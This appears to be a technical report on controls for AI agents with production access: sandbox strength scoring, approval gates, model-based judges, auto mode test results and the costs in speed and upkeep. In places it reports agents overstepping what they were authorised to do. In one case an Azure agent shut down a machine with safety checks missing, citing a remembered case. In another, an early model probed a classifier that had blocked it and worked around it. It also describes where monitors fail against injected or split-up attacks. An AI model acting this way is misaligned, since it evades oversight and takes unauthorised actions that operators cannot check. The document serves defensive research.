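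NVIDIA's *policy schema* offers a similar choice for file rules that use Landlock. In `best_effort` mode, the sandbox skips a path it can't open, logs a warning and enforces the remaining rules. In `hard_requirement` mode, the same failure stops the sandbox from starting. Skipping one path is a smaller failure than losing the whole sandbox, but the skipped path might hold the agent's keys.

An agent that refuses to start without its sandbox may be unavailable to repair the outage that broke the sandbox. For an agent with production credentials, that is usually still better than running unprotected, because a person can take over the repair, whereas an unprotected agent may go unnoticed.

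### A scale from voluntary to structural enforcement

The *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)* is the public scoring scheme that Coder's chief executive applied to the OpenAI incident. It divides a sandbox into seven layers, including host isolation, files, network and credentials, and rates the strength of each from 0 to 4. It appeared in March 2026, and its first version is still open for community review.

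The third column of the table lists mechanisms that the taxonomy scores. The last column applies the taxonomy's definitions to other controls and situations, so those placements are interpretations, not published scores.

| Strength | Definition | Scored in the taxonomy | Placed here by interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: none | Nothing enforces a limit | Unrestricted network access | GitLab's network rules when the sandbox fails to start |
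| 1: cooperative | The agent's program can ignore, avoid or reverse the control | A proxy address in a setting; a list of blocked commands | A hook that the agent's code can alter; eBPF rules in a guest where the agent has full rights |
| 2: software-enforced | A separate program enforces the limit, and only the operator can change it | A policy engine; a proxy that receives all traffic through a firewall redirect | A hook in a separate trusted runtime; an identity check at a remote service |
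| 3: kernel-enforced | The kernel enforces a limit that nobody can weaken during the session | Landlock; seccomp; gVisor | eBPF rules in the host's kernel, if nobody can update them during the session |
| 4: structural | Hardware enforces the limit, or the protected resource is absent | A microVM; no network device; a credential proxy outside the sandbox | Microsoft's credential handles |

The same control can score differently depending on where it runs. A hook gets 1 if the agent's code can alter it and 2 if the harness runs elsewhere. Similarly, in the taxonomy, a layer enforced inside the sandbox can't be stronger than the isolation around it, but a credential proxy or log outside the sandbox can score higher.

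Some of the scores are debatable. The scoring rules give a 3 to any control where the kernel refuses the system call, but they also reserve 3 for limits that even the operator can't weaken during a session. BPFence meets only the first condition, because its daemon can update its rules at any time. The scoring rules also cap any control with an "escape hatch" at 1. Read literally, that cap would apply to Claude Code on a user's machine, where an outside process can run a command unsandboxed, but the taxonomy gives its isolation a 3.

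The scale rates types of mechanism, not how well a particular product implements them. MicroVMs get 4 and gVisor gets 3, although Anthropic considers them equally strong when correctly configured. An external credential proxy also gets 4, but that rating wouldn't have shown Docker's users that their proxy could send keys to an unapproved destination.

Averaging the scores across layers would hide the most important weaknesses. The taxonomy gives E2B, a cloud service for running agents' code, 4 for isolation from the host but 1 for credentials, because the agent can read them in environment variables. The taxonomy describes a strong virtual machine with an open network and exposed credentials as the most common setup, and says it gives a false sense of security.

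The taxonomy recommends combining products and taking the highest score in each layer. That works only if the stronger control replaces the weaker one or covers the same routes. If an operator adds a credential proxy to a sandbox but leaves the original keys in the sandbox's environment variables, the agent can still read those keys.

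## Whether the control can recognise a harmful use of valid access

Azure SRE Agent shut down a virtual machine with two of the agent's five safety checks missing. The credential, destination and command were all permitted. Each of the four controls could have inspected part of that action, but only the harness had a record of the checks.

| Control | Information available at the shutdown | Information missing |
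|---|---|---|
| Sandbox and network boundary | The destination and, if the proxy terminates TLS, the operation and the machine's name | Which checks the agent had completed |
| Workload-bound policy | Who was asking, and whether they could shut down this machine | Whether the conditions for using that permission had been met |
| In-process enforcement | The tool call, its arguments, and all earlier calls and results | The shutdown itself, if a script requested it |
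| Kernel-level mediation | The program that ran and the address it contacted | The contents of an encrypted request, and usually the results of the checks |

Even with a complete record, the shutdown goes ahead unless a rule, a person or a model uses that record to flag that it has to wait. A rule works if somebody has listed the checks in advance, as Microsoft had, but an agent that repairs cloud systems also encounters situations that nobody has listed.

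### Operation, target and evidence

Microsoft now lets the agent read freely, makes every change wait for a person's approval, and blocks deletions. These rules are easy to understand and enforce, but they treat all changes alike, so restarting a test server needs the same approval as shutting down a machine that a critical service depends on.

Microsoft says the same operation can be routine or catastrophic, depending on three inputs:

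- The operation: a restart is usually less disruptive than a deallocation.
- The target: it may be a disposable test machine or something production depends on.
- The evidence: the agent may have proof that a machine is unresponsive, or a check may be missing or invented.

The command gives the operation and the target's name. An inventory of the company's systems could show how important the target is. The evidence is harder to obtain because it comes from the agent's investigation and can go out of date within minutes.

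Microsoft is building a risk classifier that would use all three inputs. A guard outside the agent's reasoning loop would score each proposed action, partly on whether its evidence is current and corroborated. Low-risk actions with current evidence would proceed, while actions on critical targets or with weak evidence would go to a person. Microsoft calls this the least settled part of its design and reports no error rates.

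A classifier that relied on the agent's own report of its checks could accept a remembered case as evidence, as the agent did. It would be safer for the classifier to get the results of the checks directly from the harness or the monitoring service.

### One command, two Makefiles

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a command whose text doesn't reveal its effect. A user asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. In one workspace the Makefile deletes only the build directory, but in another it deletes the source code and the repository's history.

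The Caper system saves a snapshot before running each shell command in a container with no network access. It then gives a language model a short report of the files changed, connections attempted, output produced and secrets read. If the model approves these effects, Caper keeps them. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file, and paired each with a harmless version that had the same request and command. They then varied what the approving model could read.

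| Information given to the approver | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus effects predicted by a model | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus effects observed by Caper | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The approver prevented slightly more harm when given predicted effects than when given observed ones, but with predicted effects it still blocked most of the harmless versions. It could tell the harmful and harmless versions apart only when given the observed effects.

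This method suits local files much better than cloud systems, because Caper can't try out a virtual machine's shutdown and then undo it. Wu and colleagues suggest sending network requests to a proxy that records them and returns placeholder replies. The report would then show that the command asks Azure to shut down a certain machine, but not whether the agent had finished its checks. An attacker could also write a program that behaves well in the sandbox, or spread the harm over several commands, and the tests included no such attacker.

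### What fixed rules can tell about a command

*What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (Jing, 2026) tests a gate that uses fixed rules and no language model. Another component first turns each shell command into a structured description of the action, the files it affects and the program it runs. The gate then allows the action, denies it or asks for review.

Jing had tested the design on 313 Windows cases and moved it to Ubuntu Linux, where 216 of the cases had an equivalent command. The cases include deleting and writing files, changing permissions and running programs.

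| Test on Linux | Result |
|---|---|
| 61 cases with fixed expected answers | The gate judged all 61 correctly |
| 216 commands carried over from Windows | The gate allowed 30 that the original answers said to deny |
| 65 scripts run without the gate | 25 had a forbidden effect |
| The same 65 scripts with the gate | None had a forbidden effect, and all 8 harmless scripts ran |

Neither the perfect score nor the 30 wrong approvals is a good estimate of the gate's error rate. The same person wrote the rules and the 61 cases. Jing attributes 11 of the wrong approvals to attacks whose harmful part was in a document or script missing from the converted command, and 9 to mistakes in converting file paths. The other 10 reflect a real design difference, because the Windows rules protected certain directories by name and the Linux gate protects areas of the filesystem.

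The study is more useful for showing what a rule that reads only the command's text can't determine:

- What a name refers to: a path in the agent's workspace can be a link to a protected file, and a renamed copy of a program is still the same program.
- What a script does: `bash payload.sh` gives only a filename, so Jing had to supply the script's contents to the gate.
- What an earlier statement changed: one statement can change where the system looks for programs, so that the next starts a different program from the one its name suggests.
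- What the same text means on another system: Windows ignores capitalisation in the names of environment variables and Linux doesn't, so a faithfully translated rule can protect the wrong location.

Jing's gate deals with the first of these by following links and comparing programs by their contents. It can't deal with the third, because it evaluates each statement separately. It can check that a command affects only the files declared for the task, but it doesn't assess the agent's reason for changing them. It also has no model of effects outside the filesystem, so it couldn't have assessed a request to Azure.

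Jing also enforced the policy with AppArmor. Eight of the 25 forbidden effects still occurred, partly because permission to write in a directory also lets a program destroy what is there.

### AgentBouncer: a model that judges system calls

Joos and Pradel (2026), in *AgentBouncer*, combine the kernel's view of operations with a language model that knows the task. The kernel pauses a tool's system calls and passes them to AgentBouncer, which runs outside the tool's container. An egress proxy supplies the address and contents of web requests. AgentBouncer then takes these steps:

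1. It looks for an earlier decision by the model on the same operation and resource in this run, and reuses it.
2. It consults a preset profile of 60 patterns, all of which allow common operations such as running system programs and reading shared libraries.
3. It checks whether the model has already approved a wider area. For example, after allowing a test to write one temporary file, the model may allow writing throughout that temporary folder.
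4. If none of these settles the request, it sends the model the request, the user's task, the current tool call and the agent's explanation for that call.

The model judges whether the operation is necessary for the task and whether it is safe. It should refuse anything unsafe, however necessary it seems, and allow anything that is both safe and clearly necessary. For other operations, the less necessary the operation appears, the more certain the model must be that it is safe.

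A fixed rule about a file gives the same answer whatever the agent's task is. Suppose an agent tries to add a line to `.bashrc`, a file of commands that run when a user opens a shell. If the task is to add a directory to the list of places where the shell looks for programs, the change is necessary. If the task is to update a README file, the change has no obvious purpose and could install an attacker's code, so the model should refuse it.

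Joos and Pradel tested AgentBouncer with 340 attacks combined with ordinary software repairs. The attacks used hidden instructions, malicious tools, planted scripts and poisoned repositories.

| Measure | No defence | AgentBouncer | AgentBouncer's preset profile without the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 99.4% | 10.6% | 0% |
| Repairs completed when there was no attack | 71.5% | 72.9% | 8.2% |
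| Ordinary tool calls that failed because of the defence | – | 0.25% | 13.9% |

The last column directly compares fixed rules with a model's judgement. Refusing everything outside the preset profile stopped every attack, but it also stopped the agent from saving changes to source code. The profile was deliberately general, and rules written for one known job would block less work. Joos and Pradel agree that fixed rules may be enough for such jobs.

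AgentBouncer added 47 seconds to a repair that otherwise took about a minute. Each model verdict took 3.3 seconds, but because of the profile and saved decisions, the model judged only about 8 of the 28,000 requests in a typical run.

Most of the 36 successful attacks consisted of actions that didn't look harmful on their own, such as reading a possibly sensitive file. The model also didn't receive the text that a program was about to write, and 5 of the 20 attacks on `.bashrc` succeeded. The saved decisions caused two failures. In one, the model had allowed a harmless read in a system directory and extended its approval to the whole directory, which contained the attacker's target.

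For the virtual machine shutdown, AgentBouncer's proxy could have sent the model the request to Azure, and the task would have mentioned the five checks. But AgentBouncer withholds tool outputs from the model to protect it from hidden instructions, and it sends only the current tool call, not earlier ones. The model therefore couldn't have confirmed how many checks had passed. If the agent's explanation had cited the remembered case, the model might have accepted it.

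### Permitted steps that are harmful together

An agent can cause harm by combining permitted steps, such as reading customer records and then sending an email. A control that checks each action separately can detect the harm only if evidence of it is still visible in the last step.

In one of AgentBouncer's tests, a malicious program read a configuration file and posted its contents to an unfamiliar server. The model allowed the read in three of the four types of attack and refused the post in all four. It didn't need a record of the read to refuse the post, because the proxy gave it the file's contents and the suspicious address. If the program had encoded the contents and sent them to an approved service, the post would have given the model much less evidence of an attack.

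Other controls keep some history, in different forms.

| Control | What it keeps from earlier steps | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| An egress proxy with a rule for each request | Usually nothing | It can't connect a request with an earlier read |
| CaMeL and FIDES | Labels that record where data came from | Operations inside a script that they don't track |
| ActPlane | Labels on files and processes | Data that passes through another service |
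| Caper | Files that a process read before it produced output or used the network, plus the conversation | Harm split across commands that each look harmless |
| Claude Code's auto mode | The user's messages and the agent's earlier tool calls | The results of those calls |

With labels, a fixed rule can cover the whole sequence. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes FIDES as Microsoft's way of using such rules to block hidden instructions deterministically. But a rule against sending out any customer data would also block a legitimate reply containing the customer's own details. To allow that reply, the rule has to specify who may receive which data.

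In Claude Code's auto mode, a language model replaces most approval prompts. If the agent writes a program and later runs it, the model is supposed to judge the program's contents, which were in the earlier tool call. Kairos's delayed changes also help with sequences of actions, because a later step can reveal the purpose of an earlier change before that change becomes permanent.

Most of this history covers only one session. Anthropic warns that hidden instructions saved in an agent's memory load again each time the agent starts, possibly long after the session in which it read them. Harm can also come after the agent has stopped, for example when an automated job runs code that the agent left in a repository. Reviewing the logs afterwards may not help, because they record a leak through a permitted tool as a successful, authorised request.

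### Resistance to attacks and recognition of mistakes

In Anthropic's figures from May 2026, the attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.7 (about 0.1% on one attempt, 5–6% after 100) measure how well the agent's own model resists hostile text. Auto mode caught about 83% of overeager actions, in which the agent goes beyond what the user authorised to pursue the user's goal. The auto mode figure is more relevant to the virtual machine shutdown, which involved no attacker.

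Resistance to attacks has since improved. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes attack success rates for Claude Opus 5 of 0.2% on one attempt and 2.0% within 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. These figures come from a different benchmark than those for Opus 4.7, so the two sets can't be compared directly. Attacks on Muse Spark, the best model from another company in that comparison, succeeded within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time.

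No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios when Opus 5 ran in Anthropic's own software, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The model's system card gives an attack success rate of 3.7% in Anthropic's browser tests without the additional safeguards, down from 31.5% for Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports another test, in which an outside company made 720 attempts to hijack agents running in auto mode and none succeeded. Attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without auto mode, so this test shows little about what auto mode added. The attackers had also optimised their attacks against an older model.

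### How often auto mode misses a dangerous action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains where the 83% comes from. Fixed rules allow reading and editing files within the project, and a language model judges most other actions. The model first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking, then reconsiders any action it flagged. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision.

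The 83% comes from only 52 real overeager actions, of which auto mode missed about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the approving model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't authorise overwriting a branch's history. The agent in the Azure case made a similar mistake when it treated an earlier safe shutdown as grounds for a new one.

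| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 52 real overeager actions and 10,000 ordinary tool calls | 17% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% | Not measured |
| Clearly dangerous commands, also shown to 1,053 paid testers | 11% | Not reported |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% | Not reported |
| Deliberately ambiguous requests for maintenance work | 81.0% | 19.8% |

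The first four rows come from Anthropic, although Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied the attacks in the fourth. Auto mode missed 12% of those attacks before Anthropic improved it, and part of the improvement carried over to attacks Anthropic had never been given.

The last row comes from an independent study that BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises. Its 128 scenarios covered cleaning up branches and build files, cancelling jobs and restarting services. Fixed rules let some harmful actions through without sending them to the approving model, and the model missed 70.3% of the harmful actions it did judge. The study used an earlier version of auto mode and deliberately unclear requests, but it is still the closest of these tests to Azure SRE Agent's work, where an alert may not state exactly what the agent is allowed to do.

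These results suggest that auto mode is good at catching actions that would look dangerous in most circumstances, but much worse at deciding whether an ambiguous request covers a particular action. Microsoft's classifier will have to make many such decisions about ambiguous requests.

### Fixed limits around a fallible judge

The programmer Simon Willison distrusts AI-based protection against prompt injection because the same input can produce different decisions. He wants agents to run in a sandbox that deterministically restricts access to files and the network. He also points out that auto mode's default rules allowed an agent to install the packages a project lists, and an attacker might have compromised one of them.

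His argument is strong for limits an operator can state in advance, such as keeping production keys out of the agent's environment. It doesn't settle what to do about an action the sandbox has to permit. Anthropic likewise describes auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox. It has since added rules that forbid some actions, such as sending secrets outside, even if the user asks for them.

An agent may also learn how to get past a model that judges it. During internal use, a pull-request classifier wrongly blocked an early version of Opus 5. The agent ran the classifier itself, tested parts of the input to find what had triggered the block, and worked around it. Anthropic saw attempts to get around classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. Still, an operator has good reason to prevent the agent from freely querying the model that approves its actions.

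A fixed rule requiring all five checks would have been enough for the virtual machine shutdown. A model is more useful when an agent proposes a repair that nobody foresaw, as long as irreversible actions still go to a person.

### Asking a person less often

According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), unattended runs on Anthropic's cloud normally start in auto mode, so the model decides on most actions that would otherwise need a person's approval. If an action matches a rule that requires approval, or the model blocks too many actions, the run pauses until somebody opens the session.

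Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. But in its own study, the 1,053 paid testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands among their approval prompts, and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The testers weren't working on their own systems, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer responsible for a live service. The decline over a session is still a reason to be wary of Microsoft's present rule that every change needs approval.

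Anthropic also found that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People reject plans for many reasons besides safety, but the difference suggests that they look more closely at a few larger decisions. A request to approve the shutdown could have listed the machine, the three completed checks and the two missing ones, giving the reviewer a clear reason to refuse.

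## What the controls cost in speed, upkeep and visibility

Automatic checks usually add milliseconds to an action, a small delay for an agent that waits seconds for each response from its model. Starting a fresh environment, running a second model to evaluate the action and waiting for a person all take longer. Operators also need staff to maintain the controls, and isolation can hide the agent from the security software they already use.

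### Starting an environment

According to Anthropic's deployment guide, Firecracker can boot a microVM in under 125 milliseconds. That excludes the time to start the container inside it, which the agent also needs. *Goldilocks Isolation* (Moore and Zenla, 2025) measured 2.4 seconds to start both on one server. Moore and Zenla work for Edera, which sells a competing product, but they also reported that Edera took 2.5 seconds in one of its two modes.

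In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) restrict an ordinary process with Landlock and seccomp instead of using a container. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) timed a container whose image (the package of files it starts from) the host had to download first.

| Environment | Time until ready | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Process restricted with Landlock and seccomp | About 0.006 s | Wang and Zheng |
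| Docker container | 0.57 s | Moore and Zenla |
| gVisor container | 0.68 s | Moore and Zenla |
| Firecracker microVM | 2.4 s | Moore and Zenla |
| Container with an image to download | 17.4 s | Sivaraman and colleagues |

The three teams used different machines, and the last figure includes loading three large Python packages. Downloading and unpacking the image took 15.0 of the 17.4 seconds, so keeping images on the host can save more time than choosing a container over a microVM.

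An operator can also start microVMs in advance, or restore a snapshot, which is a saved copy of a running environment's memory. Sivaraman and colleagues took 0.29–0.42 seconds to restore snapshots with a package already loaded. But it is hard to know which packages to load, because in 30.8% of the 6,833 agent sessions they studied, the agent imported new packages after its first step. Late imports also affect operators who block the package registry after setup, because the agent may later need a package that nobody installed.

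Two seconds hardly matter when an agent investigates an incident for several minutes, but they matter more when a service creates a new environment for every short script. Sandlock is much faster for that purpose, but its processes share the host's kernel, and Wang and Zheng themselves recommend microVMs for hostile code from many customers.

Some environments are also slower once they are running. Anthropic's guide says gVisor adds almost no time to pure computation but can slow programs that constantly open and close files by a factor of 10 to 200. The guide doesn't describe the test behind those numbers. In Moore and Zenla's measurements, a web-server test took 220 milliseconds under gVisor and 15 under Docker.

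### The delay on each action

Checking a fixed rule takes almost no time. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) reports less than a microsecond per decision when all the data is in memory. A rule such as the refund limit also has to look up earlier refunds, and the same paper reports 1–5 milliseconds for a database lookup.

How a hook runs can affect speed more than the rule it enforces. The hook in *CATP* (2026) runs a command-line program for each tool call and saves a record to disk before it finishes, and it handled only about 4.3 calls per second. One agent would rarely need more, but a busy server with many agents might.

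The best production example of a proxy that reads TLS traffic is PayPal's gateway for requests to language models, which decrypts each request, authenticates the caller, applies policy and adds the credential. In *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale*, Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues (2026) measured a median delay of 4 milliseconds, with a delay of no more than 11 milliseconds for 99% of requests. They built the gateway themselves, tested it against a simulated model service and left out the time to process replies. Programs connect to this gateway directly, so the test didn't include intercepting traffic meant for another site.

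Other measurements are similar. Kairos's proxy added about 1.2 milliseconds, and *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) reports 5.7 milliseconds for small requests through a relay in protected hardware. Much of the delay comes from reading the request rather than applying the rule. In *Enforcing Application-Layer Policies in eBPF* (2026), parsing HTTP accounted for 54% of the delay from Envoy, the proxy software that PayPal uses.

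*Connection Escrow* (2026) describes a system in which the kernel holds every outgoing connection until a separate program approves it. The hold lasted 4.3 milliseconds, of which checking the rule took 0.024. With 16 agents sharing two processors, the hold rose to 32 milliseconds because the agents and the checking programs competed for processor time. Operators should therefore measure a control under the load they expect.

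Rules that run entirely in the kernel add less overhead. For example, Zheng and colleagues measured 1.9% when ActPlane replayed an agent's actions. For workload identity, *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) estimates that issuing a short-lived credential takes tens of milliseconds. Every operation incurs that delay if each needs a new credential, but a credential that lasts several minutes spreads it over many requests.

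### Waiting for a language model's verdict

A language model takes far longer than a rule to check an operation, which has to wait for the verdict. AgentBouncer's model took 3.3 seconds per verdict. In May 2026, *Toward LLM-Assisted Policy Enforcement at the Kernel Boundary* reported measurements of a Windows design that sends uncertain operations to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, through Amazon's cloud.

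The design collected operations for up to two seconds so it could send several to the model together. With that setting, 65% of the operations sent to the model took longer than the system's four-second limit, and the slowest 1% of all operations took at least 7.7 seconds. Shortening the collection time to half a second cut the share over the limit to 7% but increased calls to the model by 71%.

The report also tested six fixed patterns that could settle obvious cases without the model. The slowest 1% of these checks took at least 3.6 seconds when they ran in the same queue as the model's reviews, but that figure fell to 1 millisecond when they ran as soon as an operation arrived. The patterns settled only about 14% of operations, so most of the rest still needed the model.

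These tests ran without the kernel drivers loaded, so they measured the time to reach a verdict but didn't block any operations. They also covered only one model and one pipeline. Even so, several seconds is too long to delay every file access, and a system that reaches its time limit has to refuse the operation or allow it unchecked. AgentBouncer is more practical because it makes nearly all its decisions without its model.

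### Who installs and maintains each control

In-process checks create work for every application team, because each harness needs a hook and each new tool may need a rule. The platform team that runs the servers, proxies and identity systems does most of the work for the other controls. Security staff usually decide the rules, but they need the application teams to explain what each agent has to do.

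A proxy moves this work from application teams to the platform team, as PayPal's gateway shows. Hundreds of applications were already using language models, so the platform team put Envoy in front of the existing service and replaced the functions behind it one at a time. No application team had to change its integration, but the platform team maintains about 52,000 lines of code and another 35,000 lines of tests, although much of this handles budgets and the formats of different model providers. Sasidharan and colleagues also try out new limits in a log-only mode, much like Prempti's.

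An outage in a shared control can also stop every agent at once. PayPal's gateway rejects requests if its policy service is unavailable. This is the safe choice, but it makes the policy service as important as the applications that rely on it.

Isolation can also break ordinary tools, which someone then has to fix. *SideKernel* (2026) put five sandbox products for coding agents on macOS through 23 tests of what an agent could do in them. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel, the paper's own system, passed 19, and the other three passed 12. The products have different purposes and Linux servers will have different problems, so the scores are mainly a reason to test an agent's real tools before choosing a sandbox.

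Many companies run agents on a managed platform, where the provider controls the host. The last column of this table describes what the customer can usually still control.

| Control | Setup | Continuing work | Without control of the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox and egress proxy | Images, network routes, and a certificate in each environment if the proxy reads TLS | Updating the allowlist and renewing certificates | The provider chooses the isolation, and the customer can add a proxy only if the platform can route traffic to it |
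| Workload identity | An issuing service and an entry for each program | Protecting signing keys and reviewing permissions | The customer usually can't install a helper on the host and has to use the provider's identities |
| In-process checks | A hook in each harness or application | Updating rules as tools change | Available if the customer supplies the harness; otherwise limited to the provider's hooks |
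| Kernel rules | A privileged program on each host | Testing every kernel update | Unavailable in the host's kernel, but possible in a virtual machine where the customer has administrator rights |

Some providers offer their own checks instead. Toyoda and colleagues cite Microsoft Foundry, which can apply rules when an agent calls a tool and when the tool returns a result. These checks need no access to the host, but they cover only calls that go through the provider's service.

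Customers may not be able to run their own microVMs, because most cloud servers are already virtual machines and Firecracker can run inside one only if the provider supports nested virtualization. Otherwise, customers have to rent a whole physical machine. Moore and Zenla put the price at over $4 an hour on Amazon, compared with under 1 cent for the smallest virtual server.

### Kernel versions

Toyoda and colleagues got ActPlane to load on one build of Linux 6.17, but it failed to load on the builds of 6.8 and 7.0 that they tried, so they had to keep the test server on the 6.17 build. That is acceptable for an experiment, but a company that did the same in production might have to delay kernel security updates, which also protect ActPlane.

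The ActPlane paper doesn't explain the failures, but eBPF programs are known to have this kind of problem. The kernel's verifier must accept a program before it can load, as *Agent-Warden* (2026) explains, and the program that loads it needs special privileges. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (2026) calls eBPF only partly portable, because the interfaces that programs attach to may change between kernel versions. Traditional kernel modules are even less portable, since each kernel version needs its own build. ActPlane is one research system, so its failures don't show how many kernels a maintained product would support.

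Sandlock doesn't use eBPF or need administrator rights, so it may work in some managed containers where ActPlane couldn't. But it won't start on anything older than Linux 6.12, so the agent can't run on an older server until somebody upgrades it.

### What security software can no longer see

Many companies install endpoint detection software, which watches the programs on a computer and raises an alarm if one behaves suspiciously. Security teams at companies evaluating Claude Cowork asked Anthropic why this software couldn't monitor activity inside it. Cowork runs in a virtual machine, which appears to software on the host as a single process with unreadable contents.

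Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs from Cowork, but says this isn't the same as live monitoring. Administrators can use the logs to work out what happened, while live monitoring might let them stop a program that is still copying files.

A microVM on a server creates the same problem. An ordinary container hides less, because monitoring software in the host's kernel can still observe its programs. An operator could install monitoring software inside the microVM, but the agent might be able to stop it.

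Monitoring what leaves the microVM restores some visibility. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a system that signs a record of each outgoing connection, each use of a secret and each file change that the agent hands back. The system doesn't record every program that runs inside the microVM. For most encrypted connections it records only the destination, so an investigator could tell that the agent had contacted GitHub but might not know what it had sent.

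Logs can also be incomplete without anyone noticing. PayPal's gateway first kept its usage records in a queue in memory, which lost some of them when it filled up or the service shut down. The team now uses the proxy's access log, which loses at most a few seconds of records if the proxy crashes.

Toyoda and colleagues point out that kernel monitoring, by contrast, also picks up programs unrelated to the agent, so somebody has to separate the agent's actions from theirs.

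### The cost of asking a person

Claude Code's users approved about 93% of permission requests, and adding a sandbox cut the number of requests by 84%. These figures suggest that users spent most of their review time on requests they were going to allow, and that a sandbox could make most of those requests unnecessary. Neither figure measures how many approvals were mistakes.

Waiting for a person to answer an agent's requests takes much longer than any automatic check. If a job produces 100 requests and a person takes two minutes to answer each one, the agent waits for 3 hours and 20 minutes. If a sandbox removes 84 of those requests, the wait falls to 32 minutes. A proxy that adds 5 milliseconds to each of 100 actions delays the job by half a second.

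Both of Anthropic's figures come from developers' own machines, where the user knew the task and was usually there to answer. People who approve actions on servers will probably also pay less attention as requests accumulate. The 84% figure is less likely to apply to servers, because it depends on how often Claude Code requested permission before the sandbox existed.

In Tracekit Box, a connection to an unlisted address waits up to two minutes for someone on the host to approve it. At night that wait is probably wasted. Ghosh also provides a mode that refuses such connections immediately.

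A sandbox also removes fewer of the approval requests that matter most on a server. An agent can edit files and run tests in a sandbox without asking, because the sandbox contains the effects. But it can't contain the effects of restarting a production database, so the agent still has to wait if the operator requires approval for that.
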